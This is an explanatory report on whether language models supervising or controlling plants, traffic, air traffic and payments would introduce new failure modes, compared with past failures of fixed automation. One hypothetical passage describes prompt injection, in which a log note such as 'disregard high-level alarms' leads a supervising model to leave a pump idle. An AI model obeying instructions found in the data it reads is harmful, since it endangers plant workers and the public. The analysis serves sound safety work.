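# Would large language models running factories, traffic control or banking create new failure modes in critical infrastructure?

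## What would it mean for a language model to run a factory, a road network or a bank?

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose model trained on text that produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, repeats an official list of sixteen such sectors, including energy, water, chemicals, transport and financial services. Automatic controllers already do much of the moment-to-moment work in these sectors, while people supervise them. If a language model took over some of that work, would it fail in ways that the existing automation does not? The use of AI by outsiders to attack infrastructure is a separate question. The answer depends heavily on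 which part of the work the model takes over, so we start with how engineers divide that work.

### Control loops

Cruise control in a car is a control loop, which is a repeated cycle of measuring, deciding on a correction and applying it. The driver picks a speed, say 100 km/h, called the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual speed, a controller compares it with the setpoint, and an actuator opens or closes the throttle to reduce the difference.

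Factories are full of loops like this, and many use the same short rule, proportional-integral (PI) control:

u = b + K·e + I

Here u is the throttle opening, e is the error (setpoint minus measured speed), b is the opening that normally holds the speed on a flat road, K sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and I is a running total that grows for as long as an error persists. On a long hill, the K·e term alone would leave the car a little slow, because it adds throttle only while an error remains. The running total adds the remaining throttle needed to reach the set speed. The same measurements and the same running total always give the same output, so an engineer can work out the response in advance. But the controller measures only speed, so it responds in the same way to a hill, a flat tyre and a dragging brake.

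### The layers of an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and moves physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. Engineers commonly sort plant and office systems into levels numbered 0 to 5, a scheme called the Purdue model. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), for example, describes a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a heated reactor and purifies the product in a distillation column. The reaction rates are partly invented, but the control equipment follows ordinary practice.

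Level 0 consists of field devices such as thermometers, valves and pumps. Level 1 holds the local controllers, which in the acetone plant are eight PI loops, each updated once a minute. They keep temperatures, pressures and liquid levels at their setpoints, and this fast automatic work is called regulatory control. Level 2 is the supervisory equipment for a single process, including the screens on which operators see alarms (the acetone plant has 22). Level 3 covers the whole site, with production scheduling and the database of past measurements, and levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. A table in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, puts language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, away from the machinery.

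Supervisory control is the slower work of choosing setpoints, starting equipment and responding to faults. Human operators do much of it, and software does some. The software is often a model predictive controller, which forecasts the process a short way ahead and picks the moves with the best predicted results. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a regulatory layer that acts within seconds and economic decisions about production levels that are made every few hours or days.

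The safety instrumented system runs alongside all this. It typically has its own sensors, logic and valves, and when a measurement crosses a limit, it forces the process to a safe state, whatever the controllers command. The acetone reactor normally runs at about 63 °C. At 75 °C an interlock, an automatic safety rule, cuts the heating and turns on emergency cooling. The plant has eleven interlocks, and six of them cause a trip, an automatic shutdown of the whole plant. A triggered interlock stays active until it receives an explicit reset.

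The regulatory loops generate a command, the supervisor may change it, and the safety system may override both. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their language model no way to alter a trip limit or bypass an interlock. This protection still depends on working equipment, since an interlock can command a vent to open fully but cannot free a jammed valve. The control and safety systems are also not always fully separate. NIST describes modern products that combine them in a single device.

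### Roads, airspace and payments

The same division of labour exists outside factories, though the fit is looser.

| Layer | Chemical plant | Road signals | Air traffic control | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting | Thermometers, valves, pumps | Vehicle detectors, lamps | Radar, transponders, radios | Card terminals, account ledgers |
| Regulatory control | Loops that hold temperature and level | Roadside controller that times each green | Autopilot or pilot holding the assigned heading and altitude | Software that approves, queues and settles each payment |
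| Supervisory control | Operators who choose setpoints and start pumps | Traffic centre that chooses timing plans | Controllers who assign headings and altitudes | Staff who set limits, manage cash and release held payments |
| Independent protection | Safety instrumented system | Monitor that switches a junction to flashing lights if crossing roads both get a green | Collision-avoidance equipment on board | Hard transaction limits, trading halts |
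| Business systems | Orders and accounts | City transport planning | Airline schedules | Bank strategy |

The analogy is weaker in the protection row. Shutting down when in doubt is a good rule for a reactor in a chemical plant, and a road junction can fall back to flashing lights. But shutting down is a poor rule for an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, and for a bank, because halting payments leaves wages and bills unpaid.

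People also do more of the supervisory work in some systems than in others. In NIST's example of a rail control centre, software stops a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section, without a person deciding. The same guide describes air traffic control as too complex for preset rules and as requiring human operators to check that each action serves the larger purpose. A language model that took over supervision would therefore mostly replace people in a control tower, and a mix of people and programs on a railway.

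### How a language model produces a command

A language model needs other software to turn plant measurements into text and to turn its replies into commands. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, ordinary code puts the current purities, flows, feed conditions and running control error into a prompt. The model replies in short structured text with a target composition for the top product, another for the bottom product, and a reason. A rule-based checker checks whether the targets are physically possible and in the right order, and can return them for revision at most twice. A limiter then restricts how fast the accepted targets can change before they reach conventional controllers, which adjust the flows.

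What happens inside the model is a repeated draw from a probability distribution. LLMs learn by predicting the next token in a text, as Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, recount in a survey of the field. At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

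It then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, which the engineer sets. Suppose a model has written "start pump P-203" and only two continuations are plausible: B (the right pump), with a score of 3, and A (a broken one), with a score of 0. At T = 1, the model outputs A 4.7 percent of the time. At T = 0.3, it does so about once in 22,000 draws. A low temperature makes the output more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the broken pump had the higher score, lowering the temperature would make the mistake nearly certain.

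Rosenthal tuned the temperature in 225 runs, which covered 45 combinations of temperature and two other settings. With written reasoning switched off, control was close to perfect up to a temperature of 0.6, deteriorated abruptly at 0.8 and became unstable at 1.0. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered removed the instability. At the chosen temperature of 0.3, ten repeat runs produced control errors identical to seven significant figures. An engineer can therefore greatly reduce randomness, at least on a column in normal running, the only condition those runs covered.

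The other ingredient is context, the text in front of the model when it answers. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to go on. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) illustrates this with the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is acceptable when the machine's light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching in, is clear, and unacceptable when something interrupts the beam. A model that receives only the command sees identical text in both cases. If it answers "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe case and 1 − q in the unsafe one, so on average it gets one of the two right, however capable it is.

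Taukoor and colleagues then tried fifteen such pairs on four models. Without the machine's state, none could reliably tell the paired cases apart, even with the safety rules in the prompt. With the state added, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. The models were small open ones of 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the researchers largely wrote the test themselves, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, but the argument about missing information applies to any model.

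The last step is the tool call. A tool is a function that outside software runs when the model writes a request in an agreed format. A model connected to tools, usually working over many steps, is called an agent. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that can change setpoints on a physical test plant, an air dryer of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. All its commands go through one piece of code, which checks that the agent is allowed to write to that setpoint, that the value is in range, that no person has changed the plant recently, and that the change respects limits on step size, total change and the waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the code writes the value, reads it back and logs the command. It also logs any command it refuses.

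*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a general sequence for handling faults. Software builds a prompt from the plant's state, the detected fault, relevant engineering documents and the reasons any earlier proposal was rejected. The model proposes an action. A validator, which may be a set of rules, a simulation or another model, accepts or rejects it. After a fixed number of rejections, control passes to a simpler fallback mode that engineers designed beforehand.

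### Four degrees of authority

"Running a plant" can mean very different things, as a single pump fault illustrates. At the foot of the acetone plant's distillation column, liquid collects in a heated vessel called the reboiler. Pump P-203A removes it at about 27 kilomoles (a chemist's unit of quantity) an hour, and an identical pump, P-203B, stands by. Suppose P-203A stops. The level rises, and the regulatory loop responds as designed by signalling for more outflow, but the stopped pump cannot deliver it. If the vessel began in the middle of its permitted range and liquid kept arriving at the same net rate, an interlock would shut the plant down after about three quarters of an hour. To prevent that, a person or an automated system has to start P-203B.

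When the model is an adviser, it takes the alarms as input and recommends that the human operator start P-203B. The operator follows the recommendation, or notices that it is wrong and does something else. The model's errors can affect the plant only if the operator acts on them, which is a strong protection if the operator is paying attention.

A model that writes control code finishes its work long before a pump fails. It writes a rule such as "if P-203A stops, start P-203B", and a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs machinery, executes the rule identically every time, without the model. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a project at the engineering company ABB, used a model to turn plain-language requirements into graphical control logic. On 65 test cases, the model generated 98.6 percent of the correct connections without help. The remaining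 errors are dangerous because a faulty rule, such as one that omits the case where P-203B is out for maintenance, can go unnoticed for years. Engineers can at least inspect and test the rule before it goes live.

A model acting as supervisor sends the command to start P-203B and might also cut the plant's feed until the level recovers. The regulatory loops and interlocks keep running as before. The experiments of Rosenthal and of Vyas and Mercangöz use this arrangement. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar division, in which agents plan production and handle exceptions while PLCs and other dedicated software keep the repetitive, deterministic functions. A wrong command takes effect without a human checking it first, but the process around it is still under conventional control, and 45 minutes is enough time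 for a second attempt.

A model used as a direct controller replaces the level loop and calculates the outflow itself every cycle. When the pump fails, the model has to detect that its commands no longer have any effect, and if its answer is late or malformed, nothing else holds the level. Vyas, Gill and colleagues consider LLMs unsuitable for this role because their output is random and because they may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore the limits of the equipment. They base this on how the models work, and their tutorial reports no performance figures. The tutorial also rules out cloud-hosted models where a process needs a reaction within milliseconds, but allows them for slow supervisory tasks, where a decision can take tens of seconds. Even for supervisors, the evidence on timing is limited, since Vyas and Mercangöz froze their simulated plant while the model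 computed its answer.

Researchers have ranked automation by degrees for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. A recent scale for AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), ranks them by the user's role, from directing every action to only watching, with an off switch available. For infrastructure, the point where the model's output enters the control system matters at least as much. A model that supervises a plant has far less autonomy if it needs approval for every pump start than if it needs none, but the same regulatory loops and interlocks operate beneath it in either case.

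### What counts as a new failure mode

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system stops doing what it should. A useful description gives both the mechanism and the effect, as in "the bearing seizes and the flow stops." "The pump is unreliable" doesn't describe a failure mode, because it gives neither.

CISA and its partners write that adding AI to an OT network "inevitably generates new failure states". This is surely true for the purpose of updating a plant's emergency procedures, but it is also true of adding a new valve. Saying anything specific about language models requires a stricter test. Here, a failure mode counts as new if it meets at least one of three conditions, each illustrated with a hypothetical case.

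(a) The failure works by a mechanism that conventional automation lacks. For example, a technician might write "disregard high-level alarms until Friday" in the maintenance log, referring to a test rig. A supervising model reading the log for background could treat the note as an instruction and leave pump P-203B idle while the reboiler fills. Engineers call this prompt injection, and it can happen without malicious intent. It can't happen in a proportional-integral (PI) control loop, which doesn't process text. A tired human operator might well misread the same note, so a mechanism that is new to automation may already be familiar in control rooms.

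(b) A known mechanism appears in a place that was free of it. Office workers are used to software that behaves differently after an overnight update. Plant equipment mostly avoids this because, according to NIST, it typically lasts 10 to 15 years or more and any change is thoroughly tested first. If a waterworks used a cloud-hosted model as its supervisor, an update by the provider could change how the model handles a low-pressure alarm, even though nobody at the waterworks had touched anything.

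(c) A known failure occurs on a larger or more correlated scale. Operators sometimes misdiagnose a fault, and one plant trips. If two hundred plants used the same model as supervisor, and a cold night produced the same misleading pattern of alarms at all of them, the model would make the same ordinary misdiagnosis at every plant that night.

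## Where do language models already have a hand on the controls?

By late 2026, the language models that suppliers sold to industry mainly advised operators and wrote control code. The models that could change settings on working equipment were at research institutions, on a particle accelerator and an air-handling test plant. No company discussed here has publicly described a language model changing setpoints in a commercial plant without a person's approval. All these cases come from factories, refineries, utilities and laboratories, so they don't show how far road authorities, air traffic services or banks have adopted language models.

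### Advisers in the control room

In April 2026, the automation company Honeywell released the Experion Operations Assistant, which works within Honeywell's distributed control system, the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a plant. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), the assistant collects knowledge about a particular site and uses language models to analyse it in real time, to warn operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. The oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it first, and its warnings came an average of five to ten minutes before the alarm.

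TotalEnergies ran its pilot at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest residues of crude oil until they break down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes ahead. The console operator decided how to respond to each. Five correct forecasts are hard to judge without knowing how many false warnings the assistant gave and how many alarms it missed.

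In July, Emerson (2026), another automation company, announced five agents for power stations and waterworks. If a steam turbine stalls during start-up, one agent looks for the cause and recommends a fix. Another ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once. Emerson says that operators stay in control throughout. Suppliers use the word "agent" loosely, though, and some of the five may use older kinds of machine learning rather than language models.

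Press coverage can also make a plan look like a working system. In October 2026, Honeywell issued a statement about an AI platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. Trend's *Honeywell AI Platform targets $60M in annual benefits at Dangote Refinery* reported that Honeywell had launched the platform. The text of Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reported only that Honeywell had announced plans to deploy it. In both accounts, the platform helps engineers find bottlenecks and weigh adjustments, and the $60 million in annual benefits is Honeywell's preliminary estimate for a refinery at full capacity.

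Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing AI agents for industry that may do more than advise. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while plant staff stay in control of critical decisions. An agent that initiates a correction acts as a supervisor, at least for decisions the companies class as non-critical. The first applications are control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy optimisation, so a "corrective action" could mean restarting a frozen computer or changing a flow, which carry very different risks.

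Siemens (2026) describes a "Virtual Engineer" that the Brazilian glass maker Vivix built with Anthropic's model Claude. Vivix cut the time to resolve production problems by 85 percent, but Siemens attributes this to a set of nearly 30 applications that connect the company's data, so the figure doesn't measure the language model's contribution alone.

The trade press describes a more limited role for language models than suppliers do. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* finds that agents mostly coordinate the work around machines, such as by choosing which technician to send or which part to order. It also reports that few companies use them in production, partly because companies cannot yet verify outputs that vary between runs. An IEEE Computer Society article places most industrial deployments at the earliest stage, monitoring and notification.

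### Writers of control code

Siemens already sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes code for PLCs. It works inside TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. An engineer describes a machine's stations, devices and intended behaviour in ordinary language, and within minutes the agent produces a complete project for the engineer to develop further. It can also read electrical design files and resolve mismatches between the wiring plan and the software.

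Lupa.cz's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent umí nejen radit, ale i samostatně jednat* ("Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent can not only advise but also act on its own"), a promotional article, reports pilots at more than a hundred companies in 19 countries and routine engineering tasks completed up to five times faster. The agent acts on the engineering project, and the code still has to be transferred from there to a running plant.

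Rockwell Automation (2026) plans to start selling a comparable platform, FactoryTalk Conductor, in the first quarter of 2027. Customers will be able to connect a language model of their choice. In December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an agent on this platform that writes PLC code on a computer inside the factory, with no connection to an outside cloud. The agent runs in an isolated environment where it can access only the files and systems it needs for its task.

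Isolation of this kind protects against leaks and unauthorised access but not against faulty logic, because an agent with permission to write a pump rule can still write a bad one. iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas* describes how the exhibitors at Rockwell's 2026 trade fair relied on engineers to catch such errors. The engineers review each proposed change and test it on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment, before they allow it into production.

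### Supervisors on research machines

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California has given a language model access to its Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies beams of light, mostly X-rays, to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that connects to the accelerator's control system and carries out requests that physicists type in plain English.

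In one example, a physicist wanted to know whether moving certain magnets changed the size of the beam. Each device has two rows of magnets with an adjustable gap between them. The physicist asked the agent for the widest and narrowest gap of each device over the past three days, and then for a script that would move each one across that range and back while measuring the beam. The agent first wrote a complete plan, then looked up the control system's names for the relevant signals, fetched the archived readings and wrote a program that stepped through 30 gap settings, waited five seconds after each move and took five measurements. The measurements took about an hour, as they would have anyway, but preparation fell from several hours to a few minutes.

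Hellert and colleagues call this autonomous execution, but they configured the system so that an operator must approve all write access to the controls. The operator can read the program before any magnet moves, which is much easier than judging a command during a developing fault. Hellert and colleagues describe a single task in detail and report no error rate, so their work shows that the arrangement can succeed but not how often it fails. Other accelerators, fusion research facilities and major observatories are now adopting the underlying software, according to Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments*.

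There is less evidence from ordinary buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, including fifteen papers on control and optimisation. The evidence from real buildings comes mainly from one research programme, which ran for about seven and a half weeks in one office and kept people in the loop.

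At the Korea Institute of Energy Research, by contrast, agents changed setpoints without a person approving each command. *Narrow and Deep* reports 14 runs on the institute's air-drying plant, which is built from commercial equipment and used daily by several research groups. In each run, the agent received a goal, such as raising the test chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C, and permission to change one setpoint. Every ten minutes, a program prompted it to continue.

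The agents reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs, and the rule-based layer that checks commands refused 25 of the 61 it received. That share was high partly because nobody told the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were, so they had to learn this from the refusals. Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to a language model running equipment unsupervised, but it runs a test chamber, where the likely result of a bad setpoint is a spoiled experiment.

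### Direct control, by a different kind of AI

None of these suppliers or laboratories describes a language model that replaces a regulatory loop in a working plant. Other kinds of machine learning do control working plants directly, including reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to prefer those that score highly.

The Japanese company Yokogawa tested a reinforcement-learning controller on a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022, using it to control valves that experienced staff had previously worked by hand. IoT Mesh's *Erfolgreicher regulärer Einsatz der Yokogawa-KI-Steuerung bei ENEOS Materials* reports that the column's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, officially adopted the controller after a further trial of almost a year. Yokogawa has since installed several such controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia,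 on the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes how engineers trained the controllers on a detailed simulator, introduced them to one part of the unit at a time and left the plant's interlocks in place.

A controller like this turns measurements into adjustments for one process. Like a PI loop, it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, but it also can't help with a broken pump if its training didn't cover that fault. Its success, like any failure, is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model would be safe in the same position.

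News reports often use "AI" for both language models and other kinds of models. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that combine chemical theory with the results of more than a million simulations and make recommendations that operators review. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* describes AI models that send results to machine controllers in real time, for uses such as motion control, but doesn't identify them as language models. Rockwell surveyed 1,560 manufacturing leaders in 17 countries and reported that 34 percent of operations already use AI, which could mean any of these kinds of models.

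The same ambiguity affects a prominent claim about current practice. Robert Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells security monitoring for operational technology. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he writes that organisations are starting to "move AI from supporting roles into the control loop". He mentions serious conversations about using agentic AI to make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, and some early deployments.

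Lee bases this partly on what he sees among his customers, and he may well know of installations their owners haven't publicised. But he names no site and doesn't say whether the AI is a language model, and the same article promotes Dragos' monitoring product. About two months earlier, CISA and its partners had described language models as typically confined to business networks. The two accounts are compatible, because Lee is writing about early adopters, but outsiders can't check his.

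### Why operators want them

Conventional automation can respond to a fault only if someone has written the response beforehand. Hellert and colleagues explain that unexpected faults at the Advanced Light Source have no predefined solution. Operators have to work out which signals matter, retrieve their history and put together an analysis under time pressure, and the next fault will need a different analysis. Similarly, the magnet measurement needed custom software but was too rare for anyone to have built it. A language model can write a new program for each of these problems as it arises. This is the best reason for adoption, and the people who give it run the machine, although they also built the assistant. It doesn't establish whether a model can find the right response to a serious plant fault.

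Operators also want one interface to many systems. The accelerator's control system has more than 230,000 process variables, each a measurement or setting with its own technical name. A physicist can ask the agent about "beam size" and have it look for the right variable. Emerson makes a similar case for power and water plants, where staff lose time switching between tools and matching their data by hand.

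Some of the demand for AI comes from chief executives, boards and investors, who, according to Lee, are pressing plant owners to adopt it. He thinks the same products would be adopted less eagerly if they weren't called AI. He advises owners to ask how they would operate if a supplier went bankrupt and its system disappeared overnight.

Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* presents the product partly as a way to preserve knowledge as experienced workers retire. POWER's *No Boots on Deck* makes the same argument for the energy industry, where operators are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know. It also warns that software whose answers vary slightly each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a hazard in a process plant, where one wrong step in restarting an offshore field can lose a week of production.

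The staffing argument is hard to reconcile with the suppliers' assurance that a person will stay in charge. Bad advice is harmless only if someone recognises it as bad, and a plant that buys an assistant because its experienced operators are leaving will have fewer people able to recognise it.

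## How does conventional automation fail?

Most controllers that run plants, traffic signals and payments today use fixed logic, meaning rules that people wrote in advance and that don't change while the system runs. Fixed logic has a long record of failures, some very expensive. A fair test of language models compares them with that record rather than with a machine that never fails.

### What fixed logic offers

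Conventional automation always gives the same output for the same inputs and stored values, so engineers can replay a failure and find the line of code that caused it. It can also send only the commands it was programmed to send. A valve controller can set a valve anywhere from 0 to 100 percent open, but it can't order spare parts or send a command to a valve that doesn't exist. Engineers can read the code, test it case by case and sometimes prove that no sequence of inputs will ever produce a forbidden result, such as green lights on two crossing roads.

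A rule can have all these qualities and still be wrong. The cruise control described earlier keeps a running total that grows while the car is too slow. Suppose the total grows by 0.1 percentage points per second for each km/h of error, and the car spends a minute climbing a steep hill at full throttle, 10 km/h below its set speed. By the top, the total has grown by 10 × 0.1 × 60 = 60 points, although the throttle could not open any further. To bring the total back down, the car would have to travel too fast for a while, for example by 10 km/h for another minute. Engineers call this integral windup. The program follows its specification exactly, but whoever wrote the specification didn't account for the throttle's limit. Engineers usually fix this by freezing the total when the throttle reaches that limit.

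A good rule also fails if its measurements are out of date. In December 2005, the level gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank. British regulators reported in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011) that the control room's screen showed a steady level for more than two hours, so no alarm sounded. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work either. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. A supervisor could have spotted the fault by comparing the gauge with the volume arriving through the pipeline, but fixed logic makes that comparison only if someone has programmed it to.

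### An unforeseen flight plan

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans across the United Kingdom. NATS, which provides most British air traffic control, described the failure in a preliminary report in September 2023. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, examined the failure and the response in more detail.

A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. NATS receives each plan in two forms, the airline's original list and a longer list with extra waypoints. Its software uses both to extract the part of the route that crosses British airspace. For this flight, from Los Angeles to Paris, the software found the entry point. The exit point was missing from the airline's list, which the rules allow, so the software tried the next waypoint after the exit, and then the one after that.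 It matched that last waypoint, in northern France, to one with the same name in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

The software could not extract a valid British section from these two points, so it shut down, as designed, to avoid passing false data to controllers. The backup system then took over, processed the same plan with the same code and also shut down, less than 20 seconds after the plan had arrived.

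Controllers still had about four hours of flight plans in storage, and after that staff could enter plans by hand. Manual entry was so much slower that NATS had to restrict the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The system had previously handled over 15 million plans, but that did not prove it could handle this one. NATS also waited more than four hours before contacting the manufacturer, which knew the software best.

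The shutdown protected controllers from bad data, but it was out of proportion to the problem. A clerk would have set the strange plan aside and processed the next one. A language model might have done the same, which is an argument in its favour, but a short additional rule would also have worked if anyone had thought of it.

Backups have failed for similar reasons elsewhere. In January 2023, a damaged file disabled the US system that sends safety notices to pilots. Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by* (2023) reports that technicians switched to the backup, but it used the same damaged data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures for about 90 minutes. It later found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while fixing the synchronisation between the live database and its backup, according to The Hill's *FAA finds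 outage was unintentionally caused by contractors*. In Dallas in September 2025, several data lines failed and the spare capacity didn't take over properly. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA blamed a contractor for not ensuring that the spare capacity would work.

### An update that missed one server

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause in an October 2013 order against the company.

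Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program ran on eight servers. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it in the program. In 2005, the company moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and it didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and kept sending small orders, because the count no longer stopped it when the customer's order was complete.

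Knight's program generated about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Limits on individual orders helped little because each order was small and looked normal, and only the total was abnormal. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and the old function then started on those servers too.

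Fixed logic is easy to inspect in principle, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will catch a fault. At Knight Capital, the faulty function remained in readable code for nine years after anyone last used it.

### Programs that react to one another

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) identified a large automated sale as the trigger. An investment fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a major share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

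High volume usually means that many people want to trade, but much of that afternoon's volume came from fast automated traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

A simple calculation shows how such a rule can feed on itself. If each contract the program sells changes hands m times in total, its sales of s contracts a minute add m·s to the volume. With B contracts a minute of other trading, the program settles at

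s = 0.09·B / (1 − 0.09·m)

When m = 5, the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would if it ignored the volume created by its own sales. Above m = 11, its selling rate keeps growing for as long as the pattern lasts. The real market was far messier, but this is how a rule that looks cautious can lead to reckless selling when other programs respond to it.

An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange broke the cycle, and prices there began to recover. But the trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many traders' systems had paused trading because prices looked abnormal. Pausing made sense for each firm, but so many buyers and sellers withdrew that some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

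The cause of the crash is still partly disputed. The exchange's operator rejected the emphasis on the fund's sale. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. Under either explanation, the market could fail without any single program malfunctioning.

### The disruptions of November 2026

Three large failures within five days in November 2026 prompted speculation that AI was responsible. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November, the FAA halted departures nationwide on 13 November, and transactions slowed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, on 16 November. US homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence, but no public evidence supports this theory. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports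 that Mullin also called the incidents unrelated and was 98 percent certain that they weren't cyberattacks.

The FAA's network failure began during routine work at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor running the agency's telecommunications network, installed a new router there while replacing copper lines with optical fibre. The network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Older equipment became unstable, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Departures stopped for about four hours. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and some radio and radar kept working, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.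 Controllers brought the aircraft down safely.

Officials disagree about why the router flooded the network. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had tried and failed to install it on 21 October. On 13 November, the technician forced the change through without knowing that the fibre line had a fault, and this flooded a backup copper line with signals, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A day later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a misconfigured router that created a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

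L3Harris blames an incompatibility between old and new routers, while the manufacturer believes its device worked as the installer had configured it. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* adds that workers had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) notes that Bedford's explanation is preliminary. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk. All four accounts concern ordinary network equipment and the people who installed it.

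Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna traced the company's outage to a defect in a July 2026 update to the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that testing missed the defect because it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested weaker ones. Nothing went wrong for more than three months, until the company's Teams service switched its traffic to these servers while nearly 14 percent of their capacity was out of action for an unrelated reason. Microsoft says the missing capacity would have caused no trouble on its own.

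The software safeguards then spread the failure by automatically redirecting traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the affected servers were unresponsive, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). Email was down for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations and that some staff went back to paper records. Engineers couldn't fix the problem by undoing the latest change, because the defect had been there since July.

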